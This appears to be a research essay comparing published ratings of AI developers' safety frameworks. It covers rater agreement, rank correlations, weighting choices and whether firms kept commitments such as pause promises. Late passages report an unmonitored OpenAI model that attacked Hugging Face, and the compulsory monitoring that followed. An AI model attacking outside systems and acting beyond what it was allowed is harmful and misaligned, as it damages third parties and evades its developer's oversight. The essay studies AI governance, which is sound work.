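The low kappas also make the disagreement look worse than it was. Most companies scored near the top of the scale, with an average of 4.35, and kappa tends to be low when scores bunch together. OpenAI's model gave the same score as another model in 64% of comparisons and differed by two points in only 2%. The figures are rough because they come from ten companies and one run per model. Kokubu also reports both a perfect average of 5.00 for Toyota and some disagreement among the models about its scores,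 which cannot both be right.

In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), a group based mainly at Harvard, score how strongly an AI law or proposal emphasises five aims, such as national security and civil rights. They don't judge whether it would work. They interviewed 24 experts about the criteria, calibrated a model on 91 policies, and applied it to 883 more from the AGORA archive. They spot-checked its classifications of these against the archive's own subject tags.

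They also compared their model with commercial ones and concluded that the commercial models "flatten" distinctions that their own model brings out. This may well be true, but they used their own model as the standard. A commercial model that gave a bill similar scores for safety and national security would look worse even if the bill did give them equal emphasis. Independent experts would have to score the same bills to determine which model was more accurate.

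The experts also had a limited role in setting the weights. Many found the numerical weights too abstract to criticise, so the researchers asked whether the criteria and their order of priority made sense. The researchers later adjusted the weights, partly based on their own analysis of the texts. Publishing the weights lets other people change them, but it does not show that the experts would have chosen the same ones.

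### Can raters agree and all be wrong?

Agreement is evidence of accuracy only if the raters make their mistakes independently. If three models each misjudge 20% of passages and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be wrong about 10% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104). If all three misjudge the same passages, they will agree on every passage, but the vote will be wrong 20% of the time.

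Different models may make the same mistakes, because their developers train them on much of the same text and often with similar methods. They might all score a company's report too highly because its prose is confident and well organised. Kokubu had no human scores to compare with the models' scores, so the study cannot detect such errors. It recommends sending a company's report to a human reviewer when the models disagree strongly, which would have applied to three of the ten companies. This is a sensible way to save time, but it would miss cases in which every model made the same mistake.

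Using AI models to rate AI guidelines also creates a conflict of interest that mostly doesn't arise with sustainability reports, because the leading models come from the companies whose documents need rating. Wan and colleagues used a Claude agent to look for information about Anthropic, Claude's developer, among others, though people reviewed what it found and did the scoring. If a model gives the scores, a rater should check whether it scores its own developer's framework higher than other models do.

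People can share errors too. Raters may agree simply because they wrote the criteria together, and adding more raters of the same kind will not solve this. A second team with different training and no stake in the first team's criteria would be a better check, even if it were smaller.

### A double-blind test

Raters can probably agree on whether a document contains something definite, such as a named officer, a date for the next review or a reference to an external standard. The Transparency Index and the Japanese study both support this, with kappas of about two thirds. There is much less reason to trust scores on whether safeguards are "adequate" or whether a company "thoroughly" considers unknown risks. The medical results suggest that trained people may be able to make some judgements like these consistently, but only testing could show whether this applies to safety frameworks.

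Splitting a judgement into factual questions sometimes helps raters agree. To assess whether a risk officer is independent, a rater could check whether the officer reports to the board, has no responsibility for product sales, and can keep the job after opposing a release. Two raters would probably give the same answers. However, a company could meet all three conditions and still appoint someone who never objects to anything, so the scores would be more consistent but would measure independence less well.

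A fairly small experiment could show how far the harder criteria can be trusted. Researchers could choose 12 safety frameworks and 20 of SaferAI's criteria, ten about definite facts and ten about quality. Each rater would score all 240 combinations without being told which company wrote the text or seeing anyone else's scores. At ten minutes per score, this would take each person 40 hours. The raters should include people who disagree about how dangerous AI is, as well as several AI models. Specialists would recognise some of the frameworks even with the names removed, so they should record which company they think wrote each one. The researchers could then check whether recognising a company changed its scores.

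Half the raters, chosen at random, would first receive a manual with worked examples and practise on two other documents. The rest would receive only the criteria. This would measure the effect of preparation, which remains unclear from the medical studies. The researchers should report kappa separately for each criterion, because agreement on the easy criteria would obscure disagreement on the difficult ones in a single overall figure.

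They should also include a few invented passages to catch errors that raters share. One might use all the vocabulary of risk management but promise nothing, and another might make a firm commitment in plain, clumsy language. If nearly all the raters preferred the empty passage, their agreement would suggest a shared error. If their scores varied widely with or without the manual, the criterion would need rewriting. Until then, an organisation that used it should publish the full range of scores.

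## Do different assessment frameworks agree?

Stelling and colleagues scored Meta's safety framework slightly above Google DeepMind's, while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind about four times as many points as Meta. A regulator or investor who consults only one rating needs to know how different the result would be with another.

### Five companies in four rankings

Only five companies appear in all three of the main ratings of frontier developers. The table gives their scores, including those from two editions of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index.

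| Rating | Evidence | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues (SaferAI) | Frameworks from 2025 | 34% | 33% | 20% | 21% | 16% |
| AI Lab Watch | To 13 July 2025 | 27% | 17% | 21% | 5% | 3% |
| Future of Life Institute, Winter 2025 | To 8 November 2025 | 2.67 | 2.31 | 2.08 | 1.10 | 1.17 |
| Future of Life Institute, Summer 2026 | To 3 June 2026 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |

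SaferAI scored only the frameworks, and the others rated whole companies. The documents also changed between the ratings:

| Company | Version SaferAI scored | Version in the Summer 2026 evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.2 (April 2026), plus the Frontier Compliance Framework (March 2026) |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | The same |
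| Google DeepMind | An earlier version | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Meta | An earlier version | Version 1.1 (July 2025) and version 2 (April 2026) |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | The same |

The winter edition is the closer match for SaferAI's study because three of the five companies replaced their frameworks before the summer edition. Anthropic has since revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) again, and none of these scores applies to the new version, 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

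### Calculating the rank correlation

Percentages and grade averages are hard to compare directly, but anyone can compare the orders they produce. Spearman's rank correlation does this by taking the difference d between a company's two ranks, squaring it, and adding up the squares for all n companies:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)).

| Company | SaferAI rank | Winter 2025 rank | d² | Summer 2026 rank | d² |
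|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Meta | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| xAI | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 6 | | 2 |

With five companies, n × (n² − 1) is 120, so the correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7 between SaferAI and the winter edition, and 1 − 12/120 = 0.9 between SaferAI and the summer edition. The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2025 edition ranked the five companies in the same order as the winter edition, so its correlation with SaferAI is also 0.7. AI Lab Watch has a correlation of 0.7 with SaferAI, 0.8 with the winter edition and 0.9 with the summer edition.

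SaferAI's scores are identical in both calculations, so the increase from 0.7 to 0.9 came from the index, where Meta rose and xAI fell. By then the index's reviewers were reading newer frameworks than SaferAI had scored, which means the increase doesn't show that the two organisations came to agree about the documents.

### How little five companies can prove

Five companies can be ranked in 120 orders. If one of two rankings were random, it would have a 12% chance (14 of the 120 orders) of a correlation of 0.7 or more with the other, and a 4% chance (five orders) of 0.9 or more. A correlation of 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that the ratings agree at all.

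Near-ties also have a large effect on the correlation. Meta scored less than one point higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's study, and xAI scored 0.07 higher than Meta in the winter index. Reversing either result would raise the correlation from 0.7 to 0.9, and reversing both would raise it to 1.

The four rankings agree mostly on which companies lead. All of them put Anthropic first and OpenAI above both Meta and xAI. Among Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, however, the correlation between SaferAI and the winter index is −0.5, so someone choosing between those three may get different answers from different ratings.

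*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had carried out promises made to the US government in 2023. The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. SaferAI also scored these six, along with NVIDIA and Cohere, which took the bottom two places among the eight in both ratings. Two raters choosing at random would pick the same bottom pair one time in 28. This is better evidence of agreement, but both ratings depend on what companies publish, so a company that publishes little will do badly in both.

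### When an index disagrees with itself

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has rated six companies in every edition since 2023. Wan and colleagues report that Meta and OpenAI were first and second of the six in 2023 but last and second-to-last in 2025. The full orders were:

- 2023: Meta, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, AI21 Labs, Amazon
- 2025: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, Meta

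The rank correlation between the two editions is −0.66, so the index's ranking agreed much less with that of its own earlier edition than SaferAI's did with the AI Safety Index's. Some of this reflects real changes in what companies disclose. Meta's score halved between 2024 and 2025, and AI21 Labs' rose from 25 points in 2023 to 66. But the researchers had also rewritten most of the indicators, so the correlation can't separate changes in the companies from changes in the indicators.

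In 2025 the Transparency Index ranked Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI in the same order as AI Lab Watch. This is surprising, since the Transparency Index covers matters such as training data and energy use, while AI Lab Watch focuses on preventing catastrophe. A company willing to disclose one kind of information may simply tend to disclose others.

A company's rank also depends on which other companies the rater includes. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were all in the top six in the White House study but in the middle of Wan and colleagues' table. The companies above them there were IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which mainly sell to businesses. SaferAI and the AI Safety Index rated none of those three, so their top-ranked companies came first among a narrower group.

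### Shared criteria and shared evidence

The AI Safety Index relies partly on SaferAI's work, so agreement between the two is less convincing than it would be if they were independent. The index's safety-framework domain uses indicators that SaferAI developed, and SaferAI gave the Future of Life Institute the evidence behind its own ratings to use, although the institute's reviewers did all the scoring. If SaferAI overlooked an important clause, the reviewers might miss it too, and the two would agree because of the same oversight. The index also uses AI Lab Watch's list of safety research in its existential safety domain.

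To check whether the shared criteria produced the overall agreement, one can remove the safety-framework domain and average the other five. For Summer 2026, converting the letter grades to numbers gives Anthropic 2.5, OpenAI 2.1, Google DeepMind 1.9, Meta 0.9 and xAI 0.3. The order is unchanged, so the correlation with SaferAI stays at 0.9. In the winter edition, removing the domain leaves Meta and xAI tied and raises the correlation to about 0.8. The shared criteria therefore didn't produce the overall agreement, although SaferAI's published ratings could still have influenced the institute's reviewers when they graded other domains.

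The shared criteria didn't produce especially close agreement about the frameworks either. In the Future of Life Institute's winter edition, the top three companies tie on their framework grades, as do Meta and xAI, and the grades have a correlation of only about 0.6 with SaferAI's scores. The correlation is 0.9 in the summer edition, where the reviewers gave each of the five companies a different grade.

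### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

AI Lab Watch's July 2025 scorecard gave Google DeepMind 21% (SaferAI's paper cites 20%) and Meta 5%, while SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 21%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to SaferAI's focus on explicit commitments in the frameworks. Meta's framework had firmer commitments on risk modelling (working out how a model could lead to harm) and more detail on monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind's framework relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Other raters also gave credit for safety research and for the reports that companies publish with their models.

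The published weights make it possible to test this explanation. Google DeepMind's lead over Meta on AI Lab Watch was 16.4 points before rounding:

| Category | Google DeepMind's lead | Weight | Points contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 28 | 27% | 7.6 |
| Boosting safety research | 28 | 14% | 3.9 |
| Planning | 26 | 6% | 1.6 |
| Preventing scheming | 6 | 21% | 1.3 |
| Sharing information on risks | 13 | 8% | 1.0 |
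| Preparing for extreme security | 5 | 12% | 0.6 |
| Preventing misuse | 4 | 12% | 0.5 |

Risk assessment and safety research account for 70% of the lead. Both categories depend mainly on tests and research that a company has carried out, which SaferAI deliberately left out of its scores. SaferAI's explanation therefore fits this comparison well.

This explanation works less well for the AI Safety Index. Even in the safety-framework domain, which uses SaferAI's headings, reviewers put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta in both editions. Some reviewers may have given credit for things outside the document, as they did for the safety teams at Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, or given less weight to discretionary wording.

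Stelling and colleagues write that the various assessments "complement rather than contradict each other". That seems right for AI Lab Watch, since a company can promise little and still test a lot. But it overstates the agreement between the framework grades, where two sets of raters looked at much the same subject and ranked the companies in opposite orders. Someone who wants to hold Meta to its published promises will learn more from SaferAI's passage-by-passage reasons, but deciding which developer takes more precautions also requires evidence from outside the frameworks.

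### Similar orders, very different levels

Assessments that rank companies similarly can still differ on how good the companies are. OpenAI ranked first in the White House study with 83%, second in SaferAI's ratings with 33%, and third on AI Lab Watch with 17%. In the summer AI Safety Index, it ranked second with 2.28 out of a possible 4.3, or 53%.

Ratings of frameworks show the same contrast. SaferAI gave Anthropic's framework 34%. The winter reviewers gave the company's framework a C+ while the version SaferAI had scored was still in force, and the summer reviewers gave the newer documents a B-. The 34% and the B- were each the highest mark in their rating, although to most readers 34% sounds like a failure and B- sounds respectable.

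The gaps between companies also vary between assessments. xAI's score was nearly half of Anthropic's in SaferAI's study, about a quarter in the summer index and a ninth on AI Lab Watch. None of this affects a rank correlation, which uses only the companies' order.

A buyer who required suppliers to score at least half the available marks would accept OpenAI under the White House study or the summer index and reject it under the other two. The buyer would be safer choosing one rating, reading what its levels mean, and setting a requirement in those terms.

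Companies can also rank differently under a different standard. Six companies appear in both the 2023 scoring against the British government's list of 42 practices and SaferAI's study, and the correlation between their two rankings is only about 0.3. Meta came last of the six in 2023, partly because of its open-release policy, but third in SaferAI's study, which used newer documents.

The two assessments agreed that security was one of Amazon's strengths, even though its total was 58% in the first and 18% in the second. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which published the 2023 results, praised Amazon's account of how it physically protects its data centres. SaferAI later gave the company its highest mark for the security of model weights.

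### Scope, measurement and weight

Investors faced a similar problem with ESG ratings, which assess companies' environmental, social and governance performance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared ratings from six agencies for hundreds of companies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. By comparison, credit ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's have a correlation of 0.99.

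The researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories so that they could trace where the ratings diverged. They found three sources:

| Source | What differs | Share of the divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | How raters score the same attribute | 56% |
| Scope | Which attributes raters include | 38% |
| Weight | How much each attribute counts | 6% |

Ratings of AI companies differ in what they cover and how they measure it. For example, the Future of Life Institute leaves out the security of model weights, while the other raters include it but measure it in different ways. SaferAI scores how fully a company's framework describes the protection, and gave Amazon 74%. Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence of three practices, including a programme to detect insider threats, and 11 of their 16 companies got zero. AI Lab Watch asked whether companies were preparing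 to withstand the most capable state attackers, and none scored above 5%.

Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency that thought well of a company overall tended to give it better marks in individual categories. A similar halo effect could influence reviewers of AI companies. This kind of effect would make measurement differences harder to remove, because the differences would partly reflect opinions of the company.

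The percentages from the ESG study probably don't apply to AI. ESG agencies all rate whole companies, while SaferAI rates one document and AI Lab Watch rated conduct across a company, so scope is likely to matter more than it does for ESG ratings. The finding about weights is easier to check, because SaferAI publishes its scores for each dimension.

### What happens when the weights change

Suppose a rater thinks one of SaferAI's four dimensions matters twice as much as each of the others, so that it counts for 40% instead of 25% and the rest for 20%. The totals would be:

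| Dimension counted double | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 33.3 | 21.3 | 20.5 | 16.0 |
| Risk identification | 32.6 | 33.0 | 21.6 | 20.8 | 17.2 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 31.6 | 32.2 | 22.4 | 20.6 | 17.0 |
| Risk treatment | 35.6 | 34.2 | 21.0 | 21.8 | 13.8 |
| Risk governance | 37.2 | 33.6 | 20.0 | 18.8 | 16.0 |

Doubling the weight of risk treatment puts Google DeepMind above Meta. Google DeepMind's total is 0.4 × 27 + 0.2 × (22 + 21 + 12) = 21.8, and Meta's is 0.4 × 20 + 0.2 × (23 + 27 + 15) = 21.0. The order then matches the summer edition of the AI Safety Index exactly, so this one defensible change raises the correlation from 0.9 to 1. Doubling the weight of either risk identification or risk analysis instead puts OpenAI ahead of Anthropic.

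These changes only swap companies that were within about a point of each other. OpenAI outscored Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI on every dimension, so no choice of weights could put any of them above it. Similarly, in the Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and missed only two indicators that OpenAI met: disclosing rewards for finding flaws in AI systems and disclosing a policy on keeping and deleting data. A rater would have to weight those two indicators very heavily to rank OpenAI above Anthropic.

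Weights therefore matter when companies have close scores or different strengths. Before debating the weights, a rater could check whether one company leads on every dimension. If one does, the weights can't change which company ranks first.

### Two medical instruments and the same guidelines

In a medical study by Liang and colleagues, the same four appraisers assessed 23 COVID-19 guidelines at the same time with both AGREE II and its companion framework for rating recommendations, AGREE-REX.

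| Instrument | Top category | Middle | Bottom category |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGREE II | 6 "recommended" (over 60%) | 14 | 3 "not recommended" (below 30%) |
| AGREE-REX | 5 "high-quality" (over 70%) | 15 | 3 "low-quality" (below 30%) |

The nearly identical counts aren't good evidence that the instruments agree. The top categories have different cut-offs, so a guideline scoring 65% on both instruments would be in the top group for one and the middle group for the other. The top groups, of six and five guidelines, could also have anywhere from none to five in common, and about one would overlap by chance (6 × 5 / 23 = 1.3).

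The instruments' labels can also mislead. The guidelines scored lowest on "applicability" under AGREE II (an average of 38%) but highest on "clinical applicability" under AGREE-REX (57%). The AGREE II domain covers practical tools and obstacles, while the AGREE-REX domain covers whether the recommendations suit the doctors and patients they are meant for, so a guideline can easily do well on one and badly on the other. Similarly, two ratings of AI companies can both have a category called "governance" without testing the same things.

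The AGREE-REX and AGREE II assessments agreed on one weakness. Values and preferences had the lowest average score under AGREE-REX (45%), and the AGREE II assessment found that no patients or members of the public had helped develop any of the guidelines. However, the same appraisers did both assessments, so their impressions from one could have influenced the other. Separate teams would have provided a better test of agreement.

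### Do surveys of ethics guidelines agree?

The three surveys of AI ethics guidelines agree that enforcement was rare around 2020, but they disagree about which documents count as enforceable. Their samples overlap because Hagendorff and Corrêa et al. both used AlgorithmWatch's inventory to find documents. But the surveys applied quite different tests, so a mistake in one definition can't explain all the results.

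In both main samples, companies were the least likely to involve outsiders. The samples differ on how common involvement was, largely because it was defined differently in each. Like the company ratings, the surveys are more reliable for comparing groups than for judging how well any one group did.

### A common sample

Existing ratings differ in their dates, documents, criteria and raters all at once. To separate these causes, several teams would have to rate the same documents from the same evidence. They could start with the twelve frameworks in SaferAI's study and proceed in four steps:

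1. Each team scores the frameworks with its own method, using only the text.
2. Each team receives the same file of test results, research and news reports for every company, and scores again. The change in its ranking shows the effect of scope.
3. All the teams score a shared list of criteria, such as whether an outside auditor checks compliance. Differences here come from measurement.
4. The organisers apply each team's weights to every other team's scores on the shared list, which shows how much the weights matter.

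Even with twelve documents, an observed correlation of 0.7 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.9. With 50 documents, the range would narrow to roughly 0.5 to 0.8. There aren't 50 companies with safety frameworks, but the organisers could include older versions. Anthropic alone had published versions 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1 of its policy by March 2025. Versions from one company resemble each other, so they would add less information than the same number of unrelated documents.

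Scoring older versions would also show whether raters agree that a revision is an improvement. Anthropic's framework grade in the AI Safety Index rose after the company dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, for which SaferAI had given it marks. If the new version scored lower than the old one on SaferAI's criteria, the two ratings would reward opposite changes, even though both had ranked Anthropic first.

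## Do companies with better-rated documents keep their promises?

Suppose the company that sells hiring software promises to suspend sales in any quarter when its software recommends one sex at less than 90% of the rate for the other, then finds that this quarter's figure will be 83%. The company could break its promise by selling the software anyway. It could lower the promised limit to 80% a week before the quarter ends. Or it could technically keep the promise by rejecting seven of the 90 men it was about to recommend.

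None of these choices helps an applicant, but only one, selling the software anyway, breaches the document. Anyone who tests whether companies with well-rated documents behave better therefore has to decide how to count promises that a company rewrote or kept only literally.

### Developers who read a code of ethics

Researchers have tested at least twice whether reading a guideline changes the decisions of people who work in computing. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked students and professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. They told 90 participants only that the company had strong ethical standards. They told the other 78 that its culture was based on the ACM code, showed them a short version and let them open the full text.

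Everyone then considered 11 dilemmas and, for each, chose one of two actions or answered "unsure". Seven dilemmas came from discussions on a website for programmers, and four from a 1998 study of business students. One resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars pollute less whenever it detected an emissions test.

Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference on any dilemma. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code were willing to write the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

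But the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. With groups of 49 and 56 professionals, the code would have had to move roughly 27 in every 100 people from one answer to the other for the experiment to have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference. The participants also reported what they would do in an imaginary job, where neither option had consequences for them. McNamara and colleagues cite several older studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and others that found no effect.

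In a later trial, reported in *Codes of ethics in IT*, Kluge Corrêa, William Santos and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 225 students and professionals to see a multimedia version of the ACM code or not. They too found no measurable change in participants' answers, and they suggest testing more active ways of teaching a code.

Nineteen of the students in the first experiment mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards. None of them had agreed to write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 had. Students who follow such news may simply care more about ethics, but a vivid example of harm might also influence people more than a list of principles.

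Neither experiment compared a good code with a bad one, so neither can show whether a higher rating would have made a difference.

### Sixteen companies and eight promises

Companies can be held to their promises more directly than individual developers can. In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and watermarking. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024.

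Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They searched for evidence that, by the end of 2024, each company had done what it promised. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6% of them, well below the 85% agreement in the first Transparency Index. Ambiguous wording caused much of the disagreement.

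The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13%. Security for model weights was the weakest commitment, with an average of 17% according to the paper's abstract. (The results section gives 22.9%, which is impossible if, as the paper also reports, eleven companies met none of the three indicators and no company met all three. The other five could then have met at most 10 of the 48, or 21%.)

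Some of the scores overstate how well companies behaved. The commitment on watermarking had the highest average, 92%, but half the companies had no audio or image models to watermark and so satisfied it without doing anything. Its four indicators are worth 13 points, the same as Apple's total score. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other actions worked against them. For example, Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

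Other scores may be too harsh. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, but the researchers used only what the companies had released. A company that protected its model weights well but kept quiet about it, perhaps for good security reasons, would have scored zero. The 53% is therefore the share of indicators for which companies had published enough evidence, and the share they actually met could be quite different.

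The study also can't show that the promises changed anything. For example, every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, but companies normally do that to sell them. Wang and colleagues recommend that six months after making a commitment, companies report what they have done to meet it and make clear what they would have done anyway.

### Do the scores line up with conduct?

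Eight companies have both a White House score and a score from SaferAI for their safety frameworks. Six of them also have a score from October 2023, when Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues compared their policies with the UK government's 42 practices.

| Company | Policy score, October 2023 | White House score, evidence to December 2024 | SaferAI score, frameworks from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 74% | 83% | 33% |
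| Anthropic | 82% | 80% | 34% |
| Google DeepMind (White House score for Google) | 75% | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 58% | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 48% | 67% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | not rated | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | not rated | 43% | 8% |

The White House and SaferAI scores are strongly correlated, with a rank correlation of about 0.9, but the frameworks are newer than the conduct, so the ratings can't have predicted it. A company that had already tested its models and published the results would also have found it easier to write a detailed framework.

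The 2023 scores have the right timing for this comparison because they predate most of the evidence on conduct. Their correlation with the White House scores is about 0.6, but with only six companies, a random ranking would correlate at least this strongly more than one time in ten. Most of the match comes from Amazon and Meta, which rank in the bottom two on both sets of scores. Among the other four, OpenAI ranks last on the 2023 scores and first on the White House scores.

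This is the closest the published scores come to a forecast, and it supports only a modest conclusion. Companies with thin policies in 2023 tended to have thin records a year later, but the order of the leading companies did not predict their later records. Disclosure also raises a company's score in all three sets, which could produce some correlation by itself.

### How Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause

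Most of the White House commitments required little sacrifice from companies. A promise to stop training a valuable model requires much more, so it is a better test of whether a company means what it has written.

Anthropic's policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. ASL-3, for example, was mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. The table compares the policy's May 2025 version with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

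| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model in training needs better security than the company has | "We will pause training" until the ASL-3 security standard is in place | No general promise, though the company "would strongly consider pausing" |
| Competitors | The company might lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a threshold without equivalent ones | The company will delay a "highly capable" model if it has a clear lead, or to match competitors that can all make a strong case for safety |
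| Security against theft by hostile states | Required at the highest threshold for automated AI research | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Safeguards already in use | Required for the models that need them | The company will keep them or improve them, whatever competitors do |

The new promises to delay apply only to models that could replace or greatly speed up large teams of top researchers. If Anthropic has a lead, the promise lasts only until the company believes it has lost that lead.

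Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. First, tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, particularly for biological risks, so reaching one did little to persuade governments or competitors to act. Second, governments were moving slowly on safety. Third, the company might be unable to meet the highest security standards alone, since the research organisation RAND had described the top one in a report as "currently not possible". Anthropic argues that if it paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. An Anthropic executive, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

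Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. They worry that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will drop similar promises without adopting the new risk reports. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think it is better to be honest about this than to leave in place a promise the company would not follow.

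Their argument about the choice Anthropic faced in 2026 is convincing, but it doesn't help people who had relied on the promise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was easy to think the company had committed to pausing unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. A critic replied there that Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding more than a dozen times. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

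### Was it a broken promise?

On the wording alone, Anthropic did not break its promise to pause. It had ASL-3 safeguards in place in May 2025 and says it has not yet faced a situation in which it would have to fall behind to stay safe. The old policy also allowed the board to change it, provided that the company published the new version before it took effect. The promise was therefore never tested, so it can't be counted as kept either.

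Some smaller changes came much closer to the time a promise would have applied. According to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company promised in 2023 to write its ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below, because it thought the requirement would add needless complexity. Two months later it activated ASL-3 and narrowed that level's security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic said the main dangers at that level did not depend on such a theft.

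Each reason may be sound, but a company that revises a promise shortly before it falls due loses the chance to show that it would have kept it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company learned something or found the promise inconvenient. A rater could look at how often a company has weakened its document just before releasing a new model, which a score for the current text leaves out.

### The retreat at other companies

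OpenAI had changed its rules a year earlier, in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release any model with more than a "medium" risk. Under the new version, it would consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable safeguards, or a "critical risk" model if a competitor had already released a similar one. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the change as streamlining the risk levels into two clear thresholds, each with specific duties.

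Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute objected that OpenAI could now adjust its requirements in response to competitors. They also concluded that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework and that Meta had weakened its own. They thought such conditions encourage a race to the bottom. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulators' help.

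In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The institute points out that all this support depends on several companies in several countries stopping together on terms they can verify. None of the companies offered to go first or defined what would trigger a pause.

The four companies that reviewers criticised for weakening their promises to pause are also the top four in the institute's index. Mistral, which came last, has no published framework, so it had no such promise to weaken. A simple count of withdrawn promises would therefore make the better-rated companies look worse, partly because they had promised more.

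### Promises that companies kept or missed

xAI provides a clearer case of a missed promise. It released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the model card it had promised, and published one only in August. Its final safety framework also left out thresholds that had been in its draft. Since a draft is not yet a commitment, dropping the thresholds was a rewrite, while releasing the model without its card was a breach. This fits the ratings, in which xAI's framework scored poorly. Reviewers for the institute also found that xAI had no procedure connecting its thresholds to decisions about release, so crossing one need not have any effect.

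OpenAI has kept at least one promise even though doing so slowed its development work. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "critical" threshold, even if the company does not plan to release it. In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached that threshold for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company slowed its scaling and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that it also put its largest training run on hold. This was the first time OpenAI had paused development in response to safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

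In the same announcement, OpenAI admitted that nobody had been monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face. It has since made a new kind of monitoring, which uses about 20% more computing power, compulsory for its most capable training runs. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) explains that the company was also rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. A pause under the old rules is good evidence that they had some force, but it doesn't show what the company will do under the new ones.

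A month later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had intended to release in October, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, September 2026). Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The decision probably cost OpenAI money, but it is harder to say which published promise the company kept, if any, because a company's internal standards can go beyond its published framework.

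Anthropic did keep some easier promises. The company credits its old policy with pushing it to develop better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. By April 2026 it had also launched a set of ambitious security research projects and finished an internal report on data retention, two goals from the safety roadmap it had published that February. These are real steps, but Anthropic chose the goals and judged its own progress, and the first goal required only launching the projects, which is much easier than completing them.

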